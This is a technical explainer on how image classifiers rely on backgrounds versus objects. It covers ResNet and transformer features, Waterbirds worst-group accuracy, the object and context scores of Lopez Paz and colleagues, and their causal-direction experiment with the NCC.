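# Context reliance in image classifiers: measuring whether features respond to the object or to its surroundings

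## Objects, surroundings and the features a network learns

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each category, or class, on a fixed list, such as cow, bus or garden spider. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal settings (weights) are learned from large collections of labelled images. Ordinary training does not restrict a network to using the pixels of the labelled object. Most photographs of cows also contain grass, so a network can raise its score for "cow" partly because of the grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and a network that labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

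The context of an object is everything in the image outside it, including other objects. Context reliance is the degree to which a prediction, or one of the numbers inside the network, changes when only the context changes. One way to measure it is to black out the object, then the background, and record how much each internal number changes. This gives each number an object score and a context score. Other researchers edit backgrounds, inspect which parts of an image a network responds to, or test the network on photographs from new places. This work matters in practice because a classifier that depends on familiar surroundings may fail in unfamiliar ones.

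### From pixels to class scores

Many experiments on context use a ResNet, the convolutional network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, usually three positions wide and three high, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. The weights stay the same throughout, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and takes the previous layer's maps as input. Some layers move the filter two positions at a time, which halves the map's width and height, and the final grid is 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers in the 18-layer ResNet and 2,048 in the 50-layer version.

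The network then averages each of the 512 maps over its 49 cells, which gives 512 numbers for the whole image. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed this step, called global average pooling, in *Network In Network*. Each of the 512 numbers is a feature, and its value on a particular image is its activation. The part of the network that turns an image into features is the backbone.

A final linear layer converts features into class scores. For class $k$ it computes

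$$z_k = b_k + \sum_l w_{kl} f_l ,$$

where $f_l$ is the activation of feature $l$, $w_{kl}$ is the weight connecting that feature to the class, and $b_k$ is a constant. A positive weight means that more of the feature raises the score for the class, a negative weight that it lowers it. A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Since averaging and the final layer are both linear, their order does not matter, as Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*: the score for "cow" equals the average of the scores that the same layer would give to the 49 cells one by one. A cell over the grass therefore counts in the average exactly as much as a cell over the cow's head.

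Between layers, a ResNet applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A feature taken "before the ReLU" can therefore be negative. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016), which introduced the object and context scores, takes its 512 features before the ReLU because its statistical method requires values that can be any real number. Measuring before the ReLU can pick up changes that don't affect the network's class scores. If the value in one cell rises from −3 to −1 when the background is removed, the measurement shows a change of two, but the class scores stay the same because the ReLU sets both values to zero.

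The vision transformer produces a similar list of features in a different way. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image yields a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A linear step turns each patch into a vector of numbers (768 in the smallest of their models), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. In each of the self-attention layers that follow, the network updates every patch's vector with a weighted average of information from all the patches, computing the weights from the image's content. The original design also passes an extra vector, the class token, through all these layers and uses its final state as the feature list. Two later transformers, Swin and MaxViT, instead average over the final grid, as a ResNet does.

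### How distant pixels reach a feature

A grid cell in the top left corner can be affected by more than the top left corner of the image. The region of the input that can affect a cell's value is called its receptive field. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters give a field of 5 by 5 pixels, and each layer that moves its filter in steps of two doubles the reach of the layers after it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated the fields of common networks in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The older AlexNet and VGG-16 have fields 195 and 212 pixels wide, slightly less than a 224-pixel image. ResNet-50 has a field of 483 pixels and ResNet-101 one of 1,027, so in both networks even a corner cell can be affected by the opposite corner of the image.

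Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels near the centre of the receptive field have the most influence, which tends to fall off towards the edges along a bell curve. With $n$ identical layers, the width of the curve grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, while the full field grows with $n$. In a network they trained on street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the area with appreciable influence was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards. So a convolutional cell over the edge of a cow responds mostly to the cow and the grass next to it, and only weakly to the far side of the meadow.

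Average pooling combines responses from the object and its surroundings. If a cow covers ten of the 49 cells in the feature map, the other 39 supply about four fifths of the terms in every average, however narrow their receptive fields are.

In a transformer with global self-attention, every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on, so a cell's position is an even weaker guide to which pixels drive it. Karjauv applied the final layer of several networks to each grid cell separately and counted the images in which at least one cell outside the object's box was classified correctly. This happened in 89% of images for Swin and 90% for MaxViT, against 35% for a ResNet-50. When Karjauv blanked the object, the figures fell to 36% for Swin, 38% for MaxViT and 29% for the ResNet-50. Most of the correct labels in the transformers' background cells had therefore depended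 on information about the object that reached those cells through attention. The correct labels that remained suggest that the surroundings alone can sometimes be enough for the network to identify the class, although Karjauv warns that blanking also produces images unlike any in training.

### Marking where the object is

Blanking out an object requires a record of where it is. A bounding box is an upright rectangle drawn tightly around the object. An outline mask follows the object's contour, marking each pixel as object or not. If $x$ is the image and the mask $m$ is 1 on object pixels and 0 elsewhere, then the pixel-by-pixel product $x \odot m$ keeps the object and blanks the context, and $x \odot (1-m)$ does the reverse. Boxes are quicker to draw than masks but always enclose some background. A round object fills only 79% of its box, and a standing animal usually fills less because of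 the gaps between its legs.

Two public collections supply most of the images and annotations. ImageNet, in the 2012 version that He and colleagues used, has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, each with a single label. The validation images also have bounding boxes, but only around objects of the labelled class. A picture labelled "garden spider" may well show a web and leaves, but neither gets a box. COCO contains everyday scenes with several objects from 80 categories, with a separate outline mask for each object. It is better for studying how one object serves as context for another. ImageNet matters mainly because so many backbones learned their features from it.

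### Waterbirds: a cue that stops working

Some cues in the surroundings are spurious, meaning that they correlate with a class in the training images but are not part of the object, and may not correlate with the class in new scenes. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later used on. Relying on a spurious cue can cause errors when such a shift breaks the correlation.

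Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which they could control this separation. They took photographs of birds with outline masks, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds are ocean or natural lake on one side, and bamboo or broadleaf forest on the other. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, which gives four groups of very unequal size:

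| Bird and background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. A test set with the same proportions as the training set would barely reveal the problem. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons, which a network can tell apart by shape, number of white pixels or position in the frame. All three rules do equally well until they are tested on images in which pixel count or position no longer matches the class.

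Sagawa and colleagues therefore placed half the test birds of each kind on each background and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified every training image correctly. On the test images, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average is so much higher because it weights each group by its share of the training set. If the worst group is the smallest, a 40% error rate there lowers the average by only half a percentage point.

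*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) computes the average differently, as the plain proportion of test images classified correctly. It reports 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group for its ResNet-50. Because the averages are defined differently, only the worst-group figures can be compared, and even those come from models trained with different recipes.

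Worst-group accuracy also guarantees a minimum overall accuracy when the proportions of the groups change. If future images come from the same four groups in new proportions $\beta_g$, the overall accuracy is $\sum_g \beta_g \, \mathrm{acc}_g$, which cannot fall below the lowest $\mathrm{acc}_g$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes the measure as performance under the extreme mixture, made up entirely of the group with the lowest accuracy. The paper also shows that the measure is limited because the images within a small group can themselves change, and 56 training images represent waterbirds on land rather poorly. The guarantee also doesn't cover images outside the four groups, such as a gull in a car park.

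Recent models vary widely in their accuracy on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large general-purpose models without training them on the dataset. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 60.0% on average and 31.5% on its worst group. SAM3, a segmentation model, scored 64.1% and 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, scored 86.5% and 70.6% with a prompt that told it to ignore the background. The gaps between average and worst-group accuracy cannot come from the 95% pairing, since the models never trained on it. They may come from similar pairings in the models' own training data or from harder birds in some groups, and worst-group accuracy does not distinguish between the two. By contrast, *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on self-supervised transformers, reports 98.0% and 94.9% for a very large DINOv2 backbone applied to the central crop of each image. The paper attributes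 the central crop's strong performance to a bias in the dataset, where birds tend to be in the middle of the frame. Part of that score may therefore come from the framing.

### Information, response and dependence

Claims that a network "uses the background" can mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Whether the background carries information about the class depends only on the images, not on the network. In the Waterbirds training set it does, because 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the type of background carries no information about the class.

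Whether a feature responds to the background is a question about the backbone. One can test this by changing the surroundings while holding the object fixed and checking whether the feature's activation changes. Object and context scores address this question.

Whether a change of background alters the prediction depends on the final layer's weights as well as on the features. If the change shifts feature $l$ by $\Delta f_l$, the score for class $k$ shifts by $\sum_l w_{kl}\,\Delta f_l$. Suppose that one feature drops from 3 to 1 when sand replaces a meadow, and no other feature changes. If its weight is 0.5 for both "cow" and "horse", both scores fall by 1 and the choice between them is unaffected. If its weights are 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "horse", the lead of "cow" over "horse" shrinks by 1.6, which changes the answer only if the lead was smaller than that. Shifts in different features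 can also cancel.

A classifier does not necessarily depend on information in its training images. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) set out to use Waterbirds to test for spurious correlation in three pretrained models (DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP), but dropped it because the models did not seem to pick up the correlation at all. Individual features in those models may still react to water but have little effect on the prediction. A prediction computed from the final features can change with the background only if at least one of those features does, but a feature can react strongly to the background without changing any prediction.

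## Scoring a feature by blacking out the object or the background

The object score and the context score come from *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, by David Lopez Paz, Robert Nishihara, Soumith Chintala, Bernhard Schölkopf and Léon Bottou. The paper uses them to check a statistical test for cause and effect, but they don't depend on that test and apply to any network that turns an image into a list of features. The conference version, *Discovering Causal Signals* (Lopez Paz, 2017), calls them the "object-feature ratio" and the "context-feature ratio".

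### Three versions of each photograph

The measurement needs photographs in which someone has drawn a box around every object of a given category, such as "dog". The researchers used 99,309 COCO images, each showing at least one object from the twenty categories in Pascal VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs. These categories include aeroplane, bottle, cow, dining table, person and sofa. The researchers rescaled each image so that its shorter side was 224 pixels, then cropped it to the central 224-by-224 square.

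They then made two altered copies of each image. In the object-only image $x^o$, every pixel outside the boxes is zero. In the context-only image $x^c$, every pixel inside the boxes is zero. If a photograph has three dogs, each with its own box, the object-only image keeps all three boxes and the context-only image blacks out all three. The same 18-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet, processes the original and both copies, producing a list of 512 activations for each: $f$ for the original, $f^o$ for the object-only image and $f^c$ for the context-only image.

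"Blacking out" is a loose term here, because the team set the pixels to zero after normalising the image, which shifts and rescales the colour values before they enter the network. The usual ImageNet normalisation subtracts the average red, green and blue of the training images, so zero represents their average colour, a dull mid-grey. A black pixel would enter the network as roughly −2 in each colour channel. Using a different fill colour can change the scores.

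Each pair of scores belongs to one feature and one category, so 512 features and 20 categories give 10,240 pairs. The same pixels can be object for one category and context for another. If a bottle stands on a dining table, the table is part of the context when the category is "bottle". When the category is "dining table", the bottle probably lies inside the table's box and is blacked out with it. A feature that responds to the necks of bottles can therefore have a high object score for "dining table" as well as for "bottle".

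The team used boxes rather than COCO's outline masks, and a box around a cow usually includes some grass, so a feature that responds only to grass will have an object score somewhat above zero for "cow". Cropping a 640-by-480-pixel photograph to a square removes a quarter of its width, so a cow near the edge may be cut out entirely, and blacking out its box then changes nothing.

### The two formulas

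Write $f_{jl}$ for the activation of feature $l$ on image $j$. The scores of feature $l$ are

$$s^o_l = \frac{\sum_j \left|f^c_{jl} - f_{jl}\right|}{\sum_j \left|f_{jl}\right|}, \qquad s^c_l = \frac{\sum_j \left|f^o_{jl} - f_{jl}\right|}{\sum_j \left|f_{jl}\right|} ,$$

where $s^o_l$ is the object score and $s^c_l$ the context score. Each numerator adds up how far the activation moved, image by image, when one part of the picture disappeared. The denominator adds up the size of the activation on the untouched images. Some features in a network run in the hundredths and others in the tens, and the division puts them on a common scale: if every value of a feature doubles, both scores stay the same.

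The superscript on $s$ indicates the part of the image whose influence the score measures, while the superscript on $f$ indicates the part that is still visible. The object score therefore contains $f^c$, and the context score contains $f^o$. Measuring the object's influence requires comparing the full image with one that lacks the object, which is the context-only image. If the object score used $f^o$ instead, a feature that responds only to wheels would score close to zero, because its value is almost the same on the object-only image as on the original.

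Some machine-converted copies of the paper have an $o$ where a $c$ belongs, which makes the two formulas identical. The object score should use the difference between $f^c$ and $f$, because the sentence after the formulas describes features with a high object score as those that "react violently" when the object is erased, and only that difference measures the reaction. The conference version prints both formulas correctly, along with the definitions $f^o = f(x^o)$ and $f^c = f(x^c)$. Its only errors are in the wording, with "feature f" and "feature j" where the index is $l$, and one mention of "object-context ratios" that should be "object-feature ratios".

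Lopez Paz and co-authors let $j$ run from 1 to $m$ but do not specify whether $m$ counts all 99,309 images or only those that contain the category. The scores compare an object with its surroundings only if the sums are limited to images that contain the object. An image without a cow has no cow box, so its context-only version is identical to the original and adds nothing to the numerator of the object score. Its object-only version is entirely blank and adds a great deal to the numerator of the context score. If one image in fifty contained a cow, and the feature were about equally large in every image, including the images without cows would divide the object score by fifty.

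The researchers call the definitions heuristic, and the scores differ slightly from the idea behind them. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* introduces object features as those activated mostly inside the object's box, and context features as those found mostly outside it. The scores measure which pixels the activation depends on, rather than where in the image the feature is active. For example, a grid cell over a cow's flank has a receptive field that extends well beyond the cow, so it may be active only because there is grass around the cow. Such a feature is active inside the box but still has a high context score.

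### A worked example

A feature that responds mainly to wheels might have activations of 4, 5 and 3 on three photographs of cars. When the cars are blacked out, the activation falls to 1 in every photograph, perhaps because the feature still responds to round shapes elsewhere in the street. When the background is blacked out instead, the activations are 3.5, 4.5 and 3.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Sum |
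|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $f$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Car erased, $f^c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Background erased, $f^o$ | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | |
| Change without the car | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Change without the background | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The object score is 9/12 = 0.75 and the context score is 1/12, or about 0.08. Blacking out the cars changes the activation by three quarters of its usual size, but blacking out the street hardly changes it.

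It is tempting to read the two numbers as shares, with 75% of the feature due to the car and 8% to the street. They add up to 0.83, which leaves 17% unexplained, and for other features the total can be far above 1 or even zero. Three invented features, each with the same activations on every photograph, show how far the readings can diverge:

| Feature | $f$ | Object erased, $f^c$ | Background erased, $f^o$ | Object score | Context score |
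|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either part is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts pull in opposite directions | 2 | −4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The feature in the top row might respond to a hull meeting water. Blacking out either the boat or the sea removes that boundary, and so removes the whole activation.

A feature in the middle row might respond to wheels anywhere in the picture, with the same value whether they are on the car or on a bicycle parked behind it. Blacking out either the car or the background leaves the other set of wheels visible, so the feature's value doesn't change and both scores are zero. A feature that responds to neither the car nor the street would get the same scores. This is the most misleading case for anyone who wants to know whether a network can do without the background, because a feature with a context score of zero can still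 respond strongly to the background alone.

In the bottom row, the object contributes +6 and the background −4, for a total of 2. Contributions can be negative because the team took its features before the ReLU. Both scores exceed 1 because each contribution is larger in magnitude than their sum.

### Separating the parts of a feature

A little algebra accounts for all of these cases. Suppose that a feature is a plain sum, $f_j = a_j + b_j$, in which $a_j$ comes from the object, $b_j$ comes from the background, and a blank region contributes nothing. Then the context-only image gives $b_j$, the object-only image gives $a_j$, and the scores become

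$$s^o = \frac{\sum_j |a_j|}{\sum_j |a_j + b_j|}, \qquad s^c = \frac{\sum_j |b_j|}{\sum_j |a_j + b_j|} .$$

Each score measures the size of one part relative to the size of the total. Since $|a_j + b_j|$ is never larger than $|a_j| + |b_j|$, the two scores of such a feature add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if the two parts have opposite signs in no image. A feature whose scores add up to less than 1, like the wheel feature, cannot be a plain sum of this kind.

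To see what else can be in it, one needs a fourth run of the network, on an image that is blank everywhere. Call the feature's value on that image $e$. Now define $a_j = f^o_j - e$ as the effect of the object on its own, $b_j = f^c_j - e$ as the effect of the background on its own, and

$$i_j = f_j - f^o_j - f^c_j + e$$

as the interaction, the amount by which the two together differ from the sum of their separate effects. Every activation can then be written as $f_j = e + a_j + b_j + i_j$. Erasing the object changes it by $a_j + i_j$, and erasing the background changes it by $b_j + i_j$.

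Both changes include the interaction. For the feature that needs both parts, with $e = 0$, the separate effects are zero and the interaction is 4, so the object score and the context score both include the same 4. When either part is enough, each separate effect is 4 and the interaction is −4, so they cancel and both scores are zero.

Suppose the wheel feature scores 0.5 on a blank image. The interaction is then zero in the first two photographs and −0.5 in the third. Most of the missing 17% is the constant 0.5, which adds to the denominator in every photograph but does not change when the object or the background is blacked out.

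A ResNet feature is an average over 49 grid cells, so each cell adds to it separately, and an interaction between object and background arises only in cells that combine information from both. In a convolutional network, these cells lie mostly near the edge of the object, because the influence of pixels falls off with distance. In a transformer, patches exchange information from the first layer on, so any cell can combine the two. This makes a transformer's scores harder to split into an object part and a background part, even if the arithmetic is the same.

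### The choice of zero

Both scores divide by the size of the activation, measured as its distance from zero. Adding 10 to every value of the wheel feature, including its values on the erased images, leaves the changes at 9 and 1 but raises the denominator from 12 to 42. Subtracting 4 instead lowers the denominator from 12 to 2.

| Shift | Activations on the originals | Sum of sizes | Object score | Context score |
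|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 14, 15, 13 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| None | 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| −4 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The features in the three rows respond to cars and streets in exactly the same way. If a linear layer follows, as in a standard ResNet, its constants can cancel the differences between them. Raising feature $l$ by 10 and lowering the constant $b_k$ by $10\,w_{kl}$ for every class $k$ leaves every class score unchanged. Two networks can therefore give identical answers to every image but have different object and context scores.

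In a ResNet, the ReLU gives zero a special role for a single grid cell, but not for an average over cells taken before the ReLU. If half the cells are at +3 and half at −3, that average is zero, whereas averaging after the ReLU would give 1.5. An average near zero can therefore come from strong responses of both signs. A feature whose averages are close to zero will have very high scores for both the object and the background because the denominator is small. In general, neither score has an upper limit. Both are guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only if the feature is never negative and never rises when part of the image is blacked out.

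Adding a constant to a feature's activations does not change the ratio of its object score to its context score, because the two share a denominator. The wheel feature's object score is nine times its context score in every row, and therefore always 90% of their total. Ranking different features by their object scores is riskier, since a feature can rank low because its activations include a large constant. The team devised the scores for a causal experiment that compares average scores between groups of features, so these constants can affect its results.

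One way to remove the problem is to divide by the feature's average distance from its own mean over the same photographs. The wheel feature has a mean of 4 and lies 0, 1 and 1 away from it, a total of 2, so its scores would be 4.5 and 0.5 whatever the shift. But the scores would then compare the effect of an erasure with the ordinary variation between photographs of cars. A feature that is almost equally active in every photograph of a car is a very reliable sign of cars, but its denominator would be close to zero.

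### Direction, variation and area

The absolute values in the numerators discard the direction of change. A feature that falls from 4 to 1 when the object disappears and a feature that rises from 4 to 7 both have an object score of 0.75, although the object raises the activation in the first case and suppresses it in the second. If the feature has a positive weight for "car", erasing the car lowers the score for "car" in the first case and raises it in the second. Leaving out the absolute values in the numerators would preserve the direction, but changes of +3 in half the images and −3 in the other half would then add up to zero.

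Summing over images can also give the same score to features that behave differently. Suppose two features both have an activation of 4 on four photographs of cars. Blacking out the cars reduces the first feature to 2 in every photograph. The second, which responds to headlights, falls to 0 in the two photographs taken from the front but stays at 4 in the two taken from behind, where similar lights on other vehicles keep it active. The total change is 8 out of 16 for both, so both have an object score of 0.5. Listing the change in each photograph would distinguish them. Similarly, a context score of 0.1 may mean that a feature depends slightly on the background in every photograph or completely in one out of ten, and the second is more likely to produce visible errors when scenes change.

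Photographs with large activations count for more. If a feature has activations of 10, 1 and 1, and erasing the object changes them by 0, 1 and 1, the object score is 2/12, or about 0.17. Computing a ratio for each photograph and then averaging would give 0.67. Lopez Paz and co-authors' method prevents a photograph with an activation of, say, 0.01 from producing an enormous ratio that dominates the average.

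The scores also depend on the size of the erased region. For example, a feature's map might have the value 2 in every cell that shows anything and 0 in every blank cell. If the object covers ten of the 49 cells, the feature's object score is 10/49, about 0.20, and its context score is 39/49, about 0.80. If the object covers 39 cells, the two scores are reversed, even though the feature responds equally to objects and backgrounds in both cases. A train that fills the frame will therefore tend to produce higher object scores than a bottle on a distant shelf. This affects comparisons between a feature's scores for "train" and its scores for "bottle". Comparisons between features within one category mostly avoid the problem, because all 512 features are scored on the same boxes in the same photographs.

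Erasing an object's pixels is also different from removing the object from the scene, as Lopez Paz and co-authors point out. They describe the procedure only as a way to attribute part of each activation to the contents of the boxes. If someone drove a car away, its shadow would go with it. But when a researcher blanks out the car's box, any shadow outside the box remains, and a feature that responds to that shadow counts as responding to the context. The context score therefore reflects both the independent surroundings and traces of the object that would move with it.

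### From a feature's score to a class prediction

A high object score does not show that the network uses the feature to recognise the object. The formulas use only backbone activations, not class scores or the weights that turn features into class scores, so replacing the final classifier leaves all 10,240 pairs of scores unchanged.

With a linear final layer, a change in a feature shifts a class score by the change times the feature's weight for that class. Erasing the car changes the wheel feature by 3 on average. If its weight for "car" is 0.1, this shifts the "car" score by 0.3. Another feature might have activations around 40 that change by 4 when the car is erased, which gives it an object score of only 0.1. If its weight is 0.5, it shifts the "car" score by 2, nearly seven times as much. The object score divides each change by the feature's usual activation to make features comparable,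 so it doesn't show how large the change is in the units that the classifier receives.

The researchers used Pascal VOC images to train a separate network on top of the 512 features to recognise the twenty categories. This network has two hidden layers of 512 units each, so a feature has no single weight for "car", and the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. The same drop in the wheel feature might change the prediction a lot in a photograph where the rest of the car is in shadow, but very little in a clear side view. Measuring that effect requires changing the feature while keeping the other 511 fixed and recording how the prediction changes. Blacking out part of the image is a different experiment because it usually changes all 512 features at once.

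## The first experiment with the scores: objects, contexts and causal direction

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* introduced the object and context scores to test whether a large collection of photographs contains statistical traces of cause and effect. Its opening example is a car driving over a bridge. Removing the car would not change the bridge, but the car could not stay where it is without the bridge. In this sense, the presence of the bridge causes the presence of the car.

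To extend the idea to a whole collection of images, the researchers define $C(A,B)$ as the number of images in which removing the objects of category $A$ would make the objects of category $B$ disappear. Category $A$ causes the presence of category $B$ if $C(A,B)$ is sufficiently larger than $C(B,A)$. Photographs aren't labeled with what would disappear, so the researchers could not count these cases and looked for indirect evidence.

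### Causal and anticausal features

For a category such as "car", a causal feature responds to something that causes cars to be in the scene, such as a road. An anticausal feature responds to something that the car's presence causes, such as wheels. Wheels count as an effect because they would disappear if the car were removed, although we would normally call them part of the car.

The researchers hypothesized that anticausal features tend to be object features, since many of the things an object brings into a scene are its own parts. They expected a much weaker link, or none, between causal features and the context, because the surroundings of a car, for example, include both causes of its presence, such as the road, and effects, such as its shadow.

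### Guessing the direction from a scatterplot

To sort features into causal and anticausal, the team needed a way to guess, from the values of two variables alone, which one causes the other. Correlation cannot do this because it is the same in both directions, but other properties of a scatterplot can depend on the direction. Suppose that a cause $X$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and its effect is $Y = X + E$, where the noise $E$ is also spread evenly between −1 and 1 and is independent of $X$. For every value of $X$, the values of $Y$ cover a range of 2. In the other direction, the values of $X$ cover a range of 2 when $Y$ is 0 but only 1 when $Y$ is 1, and $X$ can only be 1 when $Y$ is 2. A straight line with independent noise therefore fits only if $X$ is treated as the cause.

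If $X$ and $E$ are both normally distributed, a straight line with independent noise fits equally well in both directions. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) explains that observations of two variables cannot determine the causal direction without further assumptions.

The team trained a small neural network, the neural causation coefficient (NCC), to recognise such asymmetries. For a scatterplot of $m$ points, it computes

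$$\mathrm{NCC} = \psi\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x_j,y_j)\right).$$

The first part, $\phi$, turns each point into a list of numbers. The network averages these lists over all the points, and the second part, $\psi$, uses the average to predict the causal direction.

Few real scatterplots have a known causal direction, so the researchers generated artificial ones. They drew values of the cause from a mixture of one to five bell curves, then passed them through a random smooth curve and added noise to get the effect. The spread of the noise varied along the curve. Each scatterplot appeared twice in training, the second time with its axes swapped and the opposite label.

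They then tested the NCC on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) describe in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. The collection has 100 pairs of real variables, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, taken from 37 datasets. The NCC chose the correct direction for 79% of the pairs, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. A difference of about four pairs is too small to establish that the NCC is better, but both results are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

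### Applying the network to image features

The researchers made a scatterplot for each combination of the 512 ResNet features and 20 categories, with one point per COCO image. One axis showed the feature's activation, and the other showed the category's score from the classifier they had trained on Pascal VOC. They used the score before it was converted to a probability.

Single features are only weakly related to most categories, so the team trained a second version of the NCC that could also recognise unrelated variables. Its training set included scatterplots that had been randomly shuffled to destroy the relation between the variables. These were labelled ½, halfway between the labels for the two causal directions. This version also reached 79% on the Tübingen pairs.

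The network's design makes its scores for the two directions add up to one, so each category has a single ranking of features from most causal to most anticausal. The researchers took the 1% of features at each end, about five per group, and compared the two groups' average object and context scores.

| Score compared | Features in each group | Categories where anticausal features score higher |
|---|---|---|
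| Object score | Top 1%, about 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Object score | Top 20%, about 102 | 16 of 20 |
| Context score | Top 1%, about 5 | No consistent pattern |

Both object-score results agree with the hypothesis. The team found no such pattern when they ranked the features by their correlation with the category or by the absolute value of that correlation. This makes it unlikely that the NCC was merely selecting the features most strongly associated with each category.

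Small denominators are unlikely to explain the result in all 20 categories. Activations close to zero inflate both a feature's object score and its context score, but the researchers found no consistent difference in context scores.

The correlation check does not rule out the possibility that the NCC is responding to the shape of each feature's distribution. A feature that responds to wheels may be near its minimum in most photographs and very high in a few, while a feature that responds to scenery may vary more smoothly. If the NCC is sensitive to that difference, it could separate object features from other features without detecting any causal relation. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, found a similar sensitivity in a different method for inferring causal direction, which compares how well a file compressor shortens the data in each direction. Replacing the values with their ranks, which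 removes most of the information about the shape of each distribution, lowered that method's performance on the Tübingen pairs by 16 percentage points.

### Twenty comparisons that share features and images

If the anticausal group had an even chance of scoring higher in each category, and the categories were independent, the probability of it scoring higher in all 20 would be $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The researchers cite this figure as strong evidence for their hypothesis. On the same assumptions, the probability of it scoring higher in at least 16 of the 20 is about 0.6%.

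However, the categories are not independent. All the comparisons use the same 512 features, NCC and classifier, and many photographs contain objects from several categories. Cows, horses and sheep have similar legs and often stand in similar fields. If the same five features were the most anticausal for all three, the three comparisons would provide little more evidence than one. If the twenty categories behaved like six independent ones, they would all agree by chance about 1.6% of the time, rather than once in a million.

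Mooij and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in the Tübingen collection. Several of its pairs relate the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail, to different measurements of their weight. These measurements are strongly correlated, so they made all the pairs from one dataset count together as one pair.

A permutation test could account for the overlap between categories. It would shuffle the object scores among the 512 features, using the same shuffle for every category, and repeat the 20 comparisons. The share of shuffles in which all 20 favoured the anticausal group would give a more realistic probability. Even a very small probability would show only that the NCC's ranking is related to the object scores, not that it reflects causal direction.

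### Whether the causal labels can be trusted

The NCC's accuracy on the Tübingen pairs is the main reason to trust its labels, but these pairs differ from image features. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that more of the causes than the effects in the collection are discrete, meaning that they take only a limited set of values. A method can use this difference to score well without detecting causation. The activations and class scores in the image experiment are all continuous, so this cue is absent there.

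Later results on the same pairs are not much better. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% accuracy on 99 of them. Stienstra compared four methods under nearly identical conditions, requiring each to output an answer for every pair, and they scored between 66% and 77%. Stienstra attributes the published accuracy of 82.4% for SLOPE, one of the four, to leaving out the pairs for which it output no answer.

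The NCC also learned only from artificial data. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, trained a different network in a similar way and tested it on types of relation missing from its training set. Its error rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training on several types of relation reduced the error to about 20% on two of the three types tested, and below that on the third. They conclude that choosing the training data amounts to making an assumption about how causes produce effects. Lopez-Paz and others had suggested, to the contrary, that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need for such assumptions.

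Artificial training data can still work on real measurements, as the NCC's 79% shows. Brogueira and Figueiredo also trained a network entirely on artificial pairs and found it competitive with other leading methods on the Tübingen collection. But they had weighted their artificial data to resemble that collection, so the result is weak evidence about image features.

In the NCC's training data, the noise is generated independently of the cause. This is unlikely to hold for image features. When the NCC is applied to a wheel feature, the other 511 features act as noise, but some of them respond to headlights or windscreens and tend to rise and fall with the wheel feature.

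The classifier takes the 512 features as its input, so changing an activation by hand can change the class score, but changing the class score has no effect on the activation. Any influence within the network therefore runs from feature to class score, even for the features that the NCC labels anticausal. The researchers, however, write that activations and class scores have no direct causal relationship, because the networks compute both from the pixels. The labels make sense only if the scatterplot preserves the causal direction between the things in the scene, such as wheels and cars. The team had no image features with a known causal direction, so they could not check this.

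### Common causes and selected photographs

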